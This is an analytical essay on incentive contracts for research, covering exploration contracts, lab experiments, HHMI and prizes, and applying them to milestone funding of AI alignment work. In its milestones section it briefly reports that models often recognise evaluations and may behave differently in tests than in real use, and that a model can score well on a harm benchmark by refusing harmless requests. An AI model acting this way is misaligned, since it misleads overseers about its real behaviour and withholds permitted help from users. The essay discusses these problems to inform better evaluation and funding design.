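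For example, suppose the familiar method works half the time, and there is a 35% chance that the new method always works and a 65% chance that it never does. Using the familiar method twice produces one success on average. Trying the new method first produces

0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025

The new method is therefore only just worth trying, although it will probably fail. With two periods, it is worth trying if its chance of working is at least one in three. With three periods, the minimum falls to one in four, because the worker has longer to benefit from a discovery.

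In Manso's model, the cheapest contract that gets the worker to explore pays nothing for success in the first period. An early bonus would encourage the worker to use the familiar method, which is more likely to succeed straight away. The contract pays for success in the second period, even after a failure, so a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

The funder may have to pay for an early failure if the new method is unlikely to work and the familiar one is tempting. Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time, while the new method has a 20% chance of working and, if it works, succeeds every time. A first-period failure is then 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely with the new method as with the familiar one, while two successes in a row are 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 times as likely. The early failure is therefore better evidence that the worker tried the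 new method. But someone who did nothing would also fail, so the contract must include a reward for later success that is large enough to make idleness unattractive.

A series of short contracts cannot achieve the same thing as cheaply. Paying for success in the first contract encourages the worker to use the familiar method, while paying for failure encourages idleness. When the new method takes much more effort than the familiar one, no series of short contracts will persuade the worker to try it. Short contracts work as well as a long one for encouraging repeated use of the familiar method. A funder that renews research grants every year based on that year's results may therefore get competent work of a kind it already knows.

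Manso assumes that the funder can recognise success and will keep a promise to pay for it later. Neither is certain in research. Scientists may spend decades disputing the importance of a finding in basic science, and a public funder's budget may change long before they agree.

### Testing the idea in the laboratory

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, asked people to run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In a letter, the previous manager, who had never tried anywhere else, recommended selling in the business district and described a recipe that worked well there. The most profitable place was a school, but a participant who moved there also had to change several other things, because the best lemonade to sell there was sweet, cheap and pink.

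Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to different contracts. They paid in "francs", worth one cent each.

| Contract | Pay | Choices away from the old location, rounds 1–10 | Finished at the best location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 50 francs a round | 60% | 60% |
| Pay for performance | Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 51% | 40% |
| Exploration | Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 82% | 80% |
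| Exploration with a threat of termination | As above, but the game ends after round 10 if profits are below 800 francs | 47% | 45% |
| Threat of termination with a payoff | As above, plus 250 francs if the game ends early | 59% | 65% |

The exploration contract paid nothing for the first ten rounds, so participants could have idled through them, but they spent about as long on each decision as those on pay for performance, and longer than those on a fixed wage. 82% of them carefully recorded their choices and profits, compared with 55% on the fixed wage. Their average profit was 111 francs a round, compared with 102 on the fixed wage and 96 on pay for performance, although they received less pay.

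The contracts might have worked as hints, since an offer to pay only for later rounds suggests there is something to discover. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed another group both the exploration and pay-for-performance contracts, then assigned each person one by rolling a die. People given the exploration contract still did better, with 69% finishing at the best location compared with 39% of those given pay-for-performance.

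The threat of termination removed most of the benefit of the exploration contract. Participants who faced it explored about as little as those on ordinary pay for performance, and some later said it had made them concentrate on the business district. A payoff for those whose game ended early encouraged more exploration. Its effect on finding the best location is less certain, because the last column of the table covers only people who got past round ten. When Ederer and Manso included the others, using their location in round ten, the improvement from the payoff was no longer statistically significant.

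This result bears directly on agencies that stop projects at milestones. ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, sets technical milestones and can end a project that misses them. Ederer and Manso deliberately chose a threshold that people could reach without exploring, and they point out that the harm from termination depends on this. If only a new approach could reach the milestone, sticking to a familiar method would not protect people from termination. In Manso's model, the threat of termination can encourage exploration if the main temptation is to do nothing, but discourages it if the main temptation is to use the familiar method.

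Stopping a line of research is different from stopping a researcher's funding. In the plan Manso calls exploration, the worker abandons the new method after it fails and goes back to the familiar one. The threat of also losing the job can make the worker reluctant to try the new method at all. An agency could end a failed project but give the team some money to write up the results and start something else.

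A second experiment shows when ordinary pay for performance is the better choice. Thirty people played a gold-mining game with the same odds as in the example above. An old mountain had a 50% chance of yielding 100 nuggets each time it was mined, while a new mountain yielded either 100 nuggets every time or nothing every time. Mining cost the player 0.25 nuggets a period on the old mountain and 0.75 on a new one.

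With a 35% chance that the new mountain was rich, a player who kept 10% of the gold from both periods could expect 9.5 nuggets from the old mountain and about 9.1 from trying the new one. A player who kept 10% from the second period only could expect about 5.6 from trying the new mountain, and at most 4.75 otherwise. As the theory predicted, 24 of the 30 tried the new mountain under the exploration contract, but only nine did under pay for performance. Exploring yielded an extra 2.5 nuggets on average but cost the player an extra 0.675, so ordinary pay for performance would have needed to offer a share of

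0.675 / 2.5 = 27%

to make exploration worthwhile for a player indifferent to risk.

When the new mountain had only a 5% chance of being rich, the exploration contract left the employer an expected 59 nuggets, compared with 76 under pay for performance. Seventeen of the 30 players stayed at home in the first period, because they earned nothing for working and there was little worth discovering. Before a funder stops paying for early results, it should therefore have some reason to think a new approach might succeed.

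Both experiments gave people quick and accurate feedback on their profits, which researchers rarely get. They also lasted about an hour, so nobody's career was at stake. A larger replication of the lemonade experiment began in 2025, according to *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry of economists' randomised trials. The updated plan called for at least 379 participants in Shanghai and 144 in Massachusetts, and the entry listed the work as ongoing in March 2026.

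### Howard Hughes investigators

Two American funders of biomedical research differ in ways that allow a test with real scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, appoints scientists for several years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health, the main government funder, has typically supported defined projects with shorter review cycles, and is less forgiving of failure when scientists apply for renewal.

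In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. They gave more weight to award winners whose earlier records made them plausible appointees. They compared how each group's work changed after the time of appointment, so that a lasting difference in ability would not count as an effect of the funding.

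The Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison suggested they would have otherwise, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. They also moved into new topics and had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that, allowing for age, were cited less than even their least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and his co-authors took these failures as a sign that the scientists were taking bigger risks, and had not simply been rising stars when Howard Hughes chose them.

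The evidence on failures is weaker than it first appears. If total output rose by 39% and the number of failures by 35%, the share of papers that failed hardly changed. The share that became very highly cited rose by about 40% (1.96/1.39 ≈ 1.41). Bolder research could explain these figures, but so could scientists becoming better at research.

Azoulay and his co-authors could match scientists only on their records, and the Howard Hughes selectors may have spotted promise that did not appear in a publication list. Their appointees also received generous funding and a prestigious title, which may have attracted better students and more citations. The study therefore estimates the effect of the programme as a whole and cannot isolate the effect of tolerating failure.

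Nintil, a blog that covers research funding, called the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and noted that Azoulay himself was unsure whether the model could work on a larger scale. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports a small elite of researchers with strong records, who may be much less likely than most to waste a long grant.

### When the funder can specify the target

Paying for a result makes more sense when the funder can describe what it wants and others can check whether they have produced it. In 2007, five governments, including Britain's, and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards an advance purchase commitment for pneumococcal vaccines, which protect children from a common cause of pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers could earn up to $7 a dose at first, but in return had to keep supplying poor countries at no more than $3.50 a dose.

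In their review of the scheme, *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Kremer, Levin and Snyder reported that companies had developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children had received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. But the first two vaccines were already in the late stages of development when donors made their pledge, so the commitment may have encouraged companies to build factories and supply poor countries more than it encouraged them to invent vaccines. Nobody can say exactly how many of those children would have been vaccinated anyway, because there is no comparable group of countries that lacked the commitment.

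British aid used prizes most directly in AgResults, an agricultural programme that DFID funded with other donors. In Nigeria, it paid companies $18.75 for each tonne of maize they collected that had been treated with Aflasafe, a product that protects crops from a poisonous mould. Abt Associates' evaluation found that many more farmers took up the treatment. But the payments rewarded companies for spreading an invention that scientists had already developed. A company could estimate how many farmers it would reach, whereas a laboratory can seldom estimate when it will make a discovery.

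AgResults also ran a research contest for a vaccine against brucellosis, a disease that spreads from livestock to people. It offered up to $30 million, including smaller payments for reaching early stages. Without such payments, a prize may attract only organisations that can afford to lose the money they spend. If an attempt costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of success, a laboratory needs a prize of $10 million to break even on average. If an equally good rival would finish earlier in half the cases where the laboratory succeeds, the laboratory's chance of winning falls to 10% and the prize must be $20 million. Several laboratories may also spend money on the same idea, though this matters less if they try different approaches.

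### Matching the payment to the research

The best way to pay for research depends mainly on how much the funder knows about the result it wants and how researchers are likely to reach it.

| Form | When it suits research | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term support with a late review | Nobody knows the best approach, but experts should be able to recognise good work later | Some recipients do little |
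| Milestones for planning only | The team is trustworthy and its plans are likely to change | The funder has little hold over a team that stops trying |
| Instalments for completed tests | The next experiment is clear but its result is not | The team does the test carelessly |
| Instalments for successful results | The methods are well understood, or only a new approach can reach the milestone | The team chooses a safe project |
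| Prize | Outsiders can check the result and several teams can finance an attempt | Small teams stay away |
| Advance purchase commitment | The product is close to ready and its makers need a reliable buyer | The funder pays for something that would have happened anyway |

A funder can also change the form of payment as a project develops. For the livestock vaccine, it could give several laboratories long grants to explore different candidates and require each to share its failures. Once one candidate had protected sheep in repeated trials, the funder could promise to buy a fixed number of doses. By then the funder could specify what the vaccine had to do, and a manufacturer could estimate the cost of making it.

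## Whether milestone funding would distort AI alignment research

AI alignment research is meant to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Some researchers look inside AI models for signs of deception, some test new ways of training them, and others try to prove mathematically that a system will stay within set limits. Much of this work is meant to reduce the risk from systems more capable than today's, so nobody can yet check whether it will succeed. Any milestone a funder can set now is only a stand-in for that goal.

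### How alignment funders pay

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, runs the Alignment Project, a fund backed by other governments, charities and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Applications are closed, and AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

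Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the fund covers 100% of a project's eligible costs, so a breakthrough earns nothing extra. According to AISI's *How to apply*, it pays grantees monthly in arrears, subject to "milestone-based reporting", with one advance payment possible in exceptional cases. This is not payment by results in the strict sense, because the funder judges the work itself and sets no price on a result, but a grantee that misses its milestones can still lose money.

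DSIT publishes the standard agreement for the projects it funds, though other members of the coalition may use different terms. Before paying a claim, DSIT must be satisfied that the grantee has done the work and paid for it. The grantee has until the tenth working day of the following month to submit the claim, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving it. Suppose a small charity starts a project on 1 March that costs £50,000 a month. If it claims in mid-April and DSIT approves the claim at once, the money may not arrive until mid-May, by which time the charity has spent about £125,000.

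If DSIT thinks a grantee is not making satisfactory progress, particularly towards the agreed performance measures, it can suspend payments, cut the grant, end it, or demand back some or all of the money already paid. If DSIT considers the problem fixable, it must first give the grantee a reasonable chance to fix it. Either side can also end the agreement with 30 working days' notice.

The effect of these terms depends on what the milestones are, and the published template leaves them blank. AISI describes one funded project that will test, among other things, whether changing part of a language model's design can speed up its training. If it doesn't, the researchers would still meet a milestone that required them to run the test and report the result, but they would miss one that required faster training, even if they did everything well.

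AISI assigns each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, who helps refine the proposal, but a panel independent of the sponsors assesses it. When a project ends, the Alignment Project team reads a final report and decides whether the grantee has achieved all the agreed outcomes. The team is therefore better informed than most aid officials, but it also reviews projects that its own organisation helped design.

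AISI's earlier Challenge Fund shows how much the timing of payment can matter. According to AISI's own website, the fund paid monthly in arrears, but according to its listing on the government's grants website, it paid at the end, after AISI approved a final report. Under the second arrangement, a team running a year-long project costing £50,000 a month would have to find at least £600,000 before receiving anything.

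The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, puts more emphasis on stopping projects. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for software teams issued that February, offered £14.2 million for work lasting 27 to 30 months. Applicants proposed quarterly milestones and revised them with ARIA's staff. ARIA decides whether a team continues, changes direction or stops based on whether it meets them, and every team faces a "go/no-go" decision after a year.

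ARIA chose its early tests with some care. The teams building the main software were unlikely to finish it within a year, so ARIA planned to assess them at that point on how well they had worked out what it needed to do. It planned to judge the teams designing the interface by reviews from other researchers in the programme. People who have to use a bad tool have a reason to say so, although they may be generous to colleagues they will keep working with.

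In June 2025 ARIA issued another call, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offering £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. It encouraged applicants to list many research directions, on the understanding that they would drop most of them. But ARIA stopped the selection close to the application deadline. In an explanation published in November, the programme's director said he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to "come online soon by default" as commercial AI improved (ARIA, 2025). According to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had already funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing proposals. Those teams lost the chance of a grant because the field had changed, regardless of the quality of their work.

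ARIA manages its smaller "opportunity seeds" less closely. It describes them as light-touch, with meetings at least once a quarter. ARIA said in its *AI Scientist Call* (2025) that its mission required "a high tolerance for failure". Firm milestones are compatible with that tolerance if a team can meet them by showing that an idea does not work.

Private philanthropy also funds much alignment research. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) relies mainly on its own staff to judge proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a panel of recommenders to value the applicants, then uses an algorithm to combine their judgements. Private grant agreements are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often payments depend on milestones. Even without milestones, an organisation that will need another grant has an incentive to show results, because the funder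 will look at what it did with the last one.

Other funders have offered prizes. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, ran a contest for ways to get an AI model to reveal what it knows. Its researchers judged the entries and gave prizes to 32 of them, although none solved the problem.

A funder can also pay retrospectively, rewarding finished work that proved useful. Researchers cannot aim at a measure that nobody has announced, but they need other money until the reward arrives and have to trust that someone will pay it.

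### Four possible milestones

If a funder paid an alignment organisation for each paper it published, the organisation could split one finding across three papers, repeat a known experiment on a newer model, or pick questions that are sure to give a publishable answer. None of this would be dishonest, and the papers might be accurate.

AI agents can write code and carry out long tasks with little supervision, which is making code and text easier to produce. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Good research judgement may therefore remain scarce for a while after code and text have become easy to produce.

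The typists' example from the incentive model can show why this matters. Let the number of papers be p = a₁ + a₂, where a₁ is real research and a₂ is padding that contributes nothing to the goal. At first, both cost the same to produce. Then AI cuts the cost of padding to a quarter, so the total cost becomes

(a₁² + a₂²/4)/2

An organisation that cares only about the money will choose a₁ = b and a₂ = 4b, where b is the payment for each paper.

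| What AI makes cheaper | Bonus (b) | Papers (p) | Real research (y) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Padding only | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Padding only | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Padding and research equally | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

If AI makes only padding easier and the funder keeps the old bonus, the funder gets two and a half times as many papers and no more research. Its best option is to cut the bonus to 0.2, which also reduces the research. If AI makes real research equally easy, the funder gains a great deal and can leave the bonus alone. Two case studies cannot show which scenario better fits alignment research, and the answer may change during a three-year grant.

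Benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks for testing AI models, look more objective, but many safety benchmarks partly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) found that models with higher scores on general tests also tended to score higher on many safety benchmarks. For instance, a model that knows more will usually make fewer false statements, even if nobody has made it more honest.

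This makes it hard to tell what a grantee has achieved. Clist and Verschoor warned aid donors that a recipient may know about improvements already on the way when the donor does not. Suppose a funder pays £10,000 for each point that a team adds to a safety score, starting from 60. A year later, the team applies its method to a new model, which scores 75 but would have scored 72 without it. The funder pays £150,000, although the method added only three points, worth £30,000 at the agreed price.

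ARIA's June call dealt with this problem by asking applicants to measure a baseline with off-the-shelf tools and to forecast their scores, allowing for general progress in AI. But the applicants made the forecasts themselves, and a low forecast makes later results look better. A safer approach is to test the same new model at the end, with and without the team's method.

A team could still raise the score easily by training a model on questions similar to those in the test. If the benchmark counts harmful answers, a model can score well by refusing so readily that it also rejects harmless requests. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use, though less reliably than people could. A training method might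 therefore improve behaviour in tests more than in real use, without the researchers intending it.

The obvious milestone for a training programme is the number of new alignment researchers it produces. A programme could raise that number by shortening the course or by admitting people who had already decided to enter the field, much as a welfare-to-work firm prefers clients who would soon have found a job anyway. To learn what the programme added, a funder would have to check what its graduates were doing a few years later and compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

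Adoption by AI developers is harder to inflate, because a company has to spend its engineers' time installing a tool. But companies are most likely to adopt tools that also improve their products or satisfy a customer. A test that reveals a dangerous flaw might delay a product's release, so few companies might be willing to use it, even if it were very valuable. A team paid for adoption would have good reason to build something less likely to cause delays.

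Of the four, adoption probably suits practical software best, and a fair comparison on a benchmark may work for a narrow technical problem. The number of papers is the least suitable, and AI agents could make it worse. Clist and Verschoor add that recipients keep finding easier ways to raise a measure, so a milestone that works in one funding round may need replacing by the next.

### Where the comparison with aid holds

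The aid evaluations did not cover alignment organisations, so applying their findings here is an inference. That inference is more reliable for some conditions than for others.

Measures that fit the goal poorly are at least as serious a problem in alignment research as in aid. A donor that pays for exam entries can later find out whether pupils learned to read, but a funder that pays for a method of detecting deception may not find out whether it still works on a more capable model until one is built, after the contract has ended.

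Clist and Dercon advised donors to use payment by results only if they could not observe the recipient's effort, and only for results that would be "extremely hard to dispute" and could "stand up in court". Alignment research often meets neither condition. An expert funder can read a team's code and discuss its failed experiments, so it can judge effort quite well. But two experts who have read the same paper may disagree about whether it makes future AI safer.

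Researchers have less control over their results than a clinic has over the number of injections it gives. They can decide to run an experiment but can't control whether the idea behind it is right. Their results may also depend on whether a company gives them access to its models or, as ARIA's applicants discovered, on how quickly the rest of the field moves.

Many people who work on alignment took the job because they worry about the risks of AI. This is the biggest difference from the recipient in a textbook incentive model. In the school example, where the best bonus is

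b = 0.8(1 − m)

an organisation with m = 0.9 shares nearly all of the funder's concern for the goal, and one with m = 0.3 shares much less of it.

| Shared goals (m) | Net value with a plain grant | Best bonus | Net value with best bonus | Net value with a bonus of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.48 | 0.08 | 2.49 | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 1.28 | 0.56 | 2.06 | 1.92 |

For the committed organisation, the best bonus adds less than 1% to the net value, which would hardly cover the cost of checking the results. A bonus of 0.8 would cut it by more than half, because the bonus would draw the organisation away from work it was already doing well. The less committed organisation does much better with either bonus than with a plain grant.

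These figures assume the same fit as in the school example. They do not measure any real organisation's commitment, but they suggest that one policy will not suit every recipient. The Alignment Project accepts applications from universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams, whose reasons for applying may be very different. ARIA's June call listed "intrinsic motivation" among its selection criteria. Selecting for commitment makes sense, but a funder that does so successfully has less need of financial incentives afterwards.

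People can also share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. A researcher may care deeply about AI risk but be too attached to a favourite theory. A conversation with a sceptical expert might help, but a bonus for papers on that theory would not.

Reserves matter in alignment research for the same reason as in aid. DSIT's grant covers only actual costs, so an organisation cannot save any of it for a bad year. DSIT can also refuse to let a grantee accept another funder's money for the same project. A large university can usually wait ten weeks for a payment, while a new non-profit with five employees may have to delay hiring.

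Vague terms add to the strain because, as Clist and Verschoor point out, some recipients dislike unknown odds even more than known risks. An organisation might be able to estimate its chance of finishing an experiment on time, but it cannot easily estimate the chance that an official will consider its progress unsatisfactory. Officials may seldom use their power to reclaim money, but a director deciding whether to offer someone a two-year job cannot count on that.

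The right length is harder to judge for an alignment grant than for an aid contract. Clist and Dercon thought that contracts of less than about five years might distort a recipient's choices. DSIT's template schedule lists six monthly instalments, although a grant can presumably run for longer. A short schedule favours research that produces something to report each month. But an alignment funder may have a good reason to want results soon, because AI is developing so quickly that a method that takes ten years to perfect may arrive too late.

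Alignment funders can probably withhold money more easily than aid donors can. If DSIT ends a grant, no child misses a vaccine, and DSIT can give the money to another team. That makes milestones more effective when they fit the goal well and more harmful when they don't. Governments could often ignore a badly designed aid contract because they expected to get the money anyway, but a small research group that depends on one grant can't ignore a badly designed milestone. The field is also fairly small, so ending a grant could break up a team that would be hard to replace.

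Alignment funders can read the work itself, and researchers who publish padded or misleading results risk losing the respect of colleagues and future employers. Both facts make crude gaming less likely than in a distant ministry. They offer less protection against effort distortion, because a good paper on a safe topic can improve its author's reputation.

Alignment research has no independent record like the household surveys that exposed Gavi's inflated vaccination figures. No survey can measure how much risk a research programme has removed. Another team can check a published result by repeating the experiment, but this does not establish that the question was worth asking.

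### The case for milestones

Unconditional grants also have failings. A team can spend two years improving a tool that nobody wants, or keep working on an idea because its members have built their careers on it. A deadline for showing results to someone else can force a useful decision. DSIT and ARIA also have to explain to Parliament how they spend public money.

Stopping weak projects early can pay for new ones. Suppose a funder supports ten projects that each cost £150,000 a year for three years, and three of them are clearly hopeless after the first year. Ending those three saves

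3 × 2 × £150,000 = £900,000

which is enough for two new three-year projects. But the funder has to identify the right three. If it also ends a promising project because its early results were disappointing, it could lose more than it gains, and early results in alignment research are particularly hard to interpret.

Written milestones can also protect a grantee. An organisation that agreed to deliver a dataset by June can show that it did so, even if the funder has since lost interest in the subject. Under a grant with no stated criteria, the organisation has to guess what will impress the funder when it applies for its next grant. Hiding the measure can discourage gaming, as the theory of strategic ambiguity predicts, but only if the funder judges well. If the funder strongly prefers one kind of research, applicants will learn to propose it.

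That can do harm even if the preferred research is better than any single alternative. Suppose ten teams each pursue a different idea with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Now suppose a funder prefers an idea with a 20% chance of being right, and all ten teams adopt versions of it to win a grant. If the idea is wrong, they all fail, so the chance that any team succeeds is at most 20%. Each team has chosen the more promising idea, but the field is less likely to succeed.

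Milestones would not solve this problem, because the same funder would write or approve them. They could make it worse by contractually binding researchers to the funder's preferred approach. AISI's research sponsors may have a similar effect if they steer applicants towards their own interests, though an applicant new to alignment may gain a lot from their advice.

### Matching the terms to the work

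Milestones suit work that the funder can specify in advance. If a team promises software that checks a particular kind of mathematical proof, the funder can test whether the software tells valid proofs from invalid ones. Other people can repeat the test, and passing it honestly requires building the software. Paying a substantial share of the price on delivery is reasonable here, provided the team can afford to wait for it.

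For an uncertain experiment, the funder should pay for a well-run test, whatever the result. To prevent a careless test, the two sides can agree beforehand how large it must be. Suppose a method for catching deceptive behaviour, if it works at all, succeeds on 20% of tasks. A team that tries it on only three tasks would still see no successes

0.8³ ≈ 51%

of the time, so a failure would mean almost nothing. With 20 tasks, the figure falls to about 1%, and a run of failures would be good evidence against the method. The funder should pay for the report of such a failure as readily as for a success.

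Financial milestones are poorly suited to early exploration. A team that is still looking for the right question needs a grant long enough to try a few and abandon them. It can still write a plan and report every quarter on what it has learned, but its next instalment should not depend on having been right. DSIT could keep monthly reports without tying payments to them, for example by paying three months in advance. The charity in the earlier example would then not have to find £125,000 before its first payment arrived.

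A funder that wants to keep some money conditional should usually limit it to a small share, especially for organisations that already care about the goal. Experience with the Girls' Education Challenge suggests that making even a tenth of the budget conditional can worry a charity's head office. A small final payment for publishing the data and code may be enough. Researchers often neglect this at the end of a project, and a reviewer can check it in an afternoon.

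The terms should also let a grantee revise its plans. DSIT can currently redefine the performance measures or change a project's scope by giving notice, while the grantee needs written agreement to change anything. A fairer rule would let either side propose a new milestone when the evidence changes and require the other to respond promptly. The funder could publish the original milestones, the new ones and the reason for the change, to prevent a team from quietly replacing every target it is about to miss.

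When a funder ends a project, it could pay the staff for a few more months, since a similar payoff encouraged exploration in Ederer and Manso's experiment. DSIT's agreement instead excludes any liability for the cost of ending employees' contracts. Researchers who know they could lose their salaries with about a month's notice have reason to choose a project that will appear to be going well at every review.

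The most important judgement should come late from people who did not choose or supervise the project. Two or three years after a grant ends, a panel could ask whether other researchers have used the work, whether it held up on newer models, and whether it changed what anyone did. Because the panel would not have set its measures in advance, researchers would find it hard to tailor their work to them. The review would still give researchers a reason to do well, because good work could earn a long grant with few conditions.

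Such a panel would also need independent evidence. A funder could set aside 5% of its budget to pay other teams to repeat important experiments, choosing some of them at random. For a programme the size of the Alignment Project's first round, that would be about £1.35 million, the price of three average grants. Repeating experiments would make a false or fragile result much less likely to earn another grant, though it would not measure how much safer AI had become.
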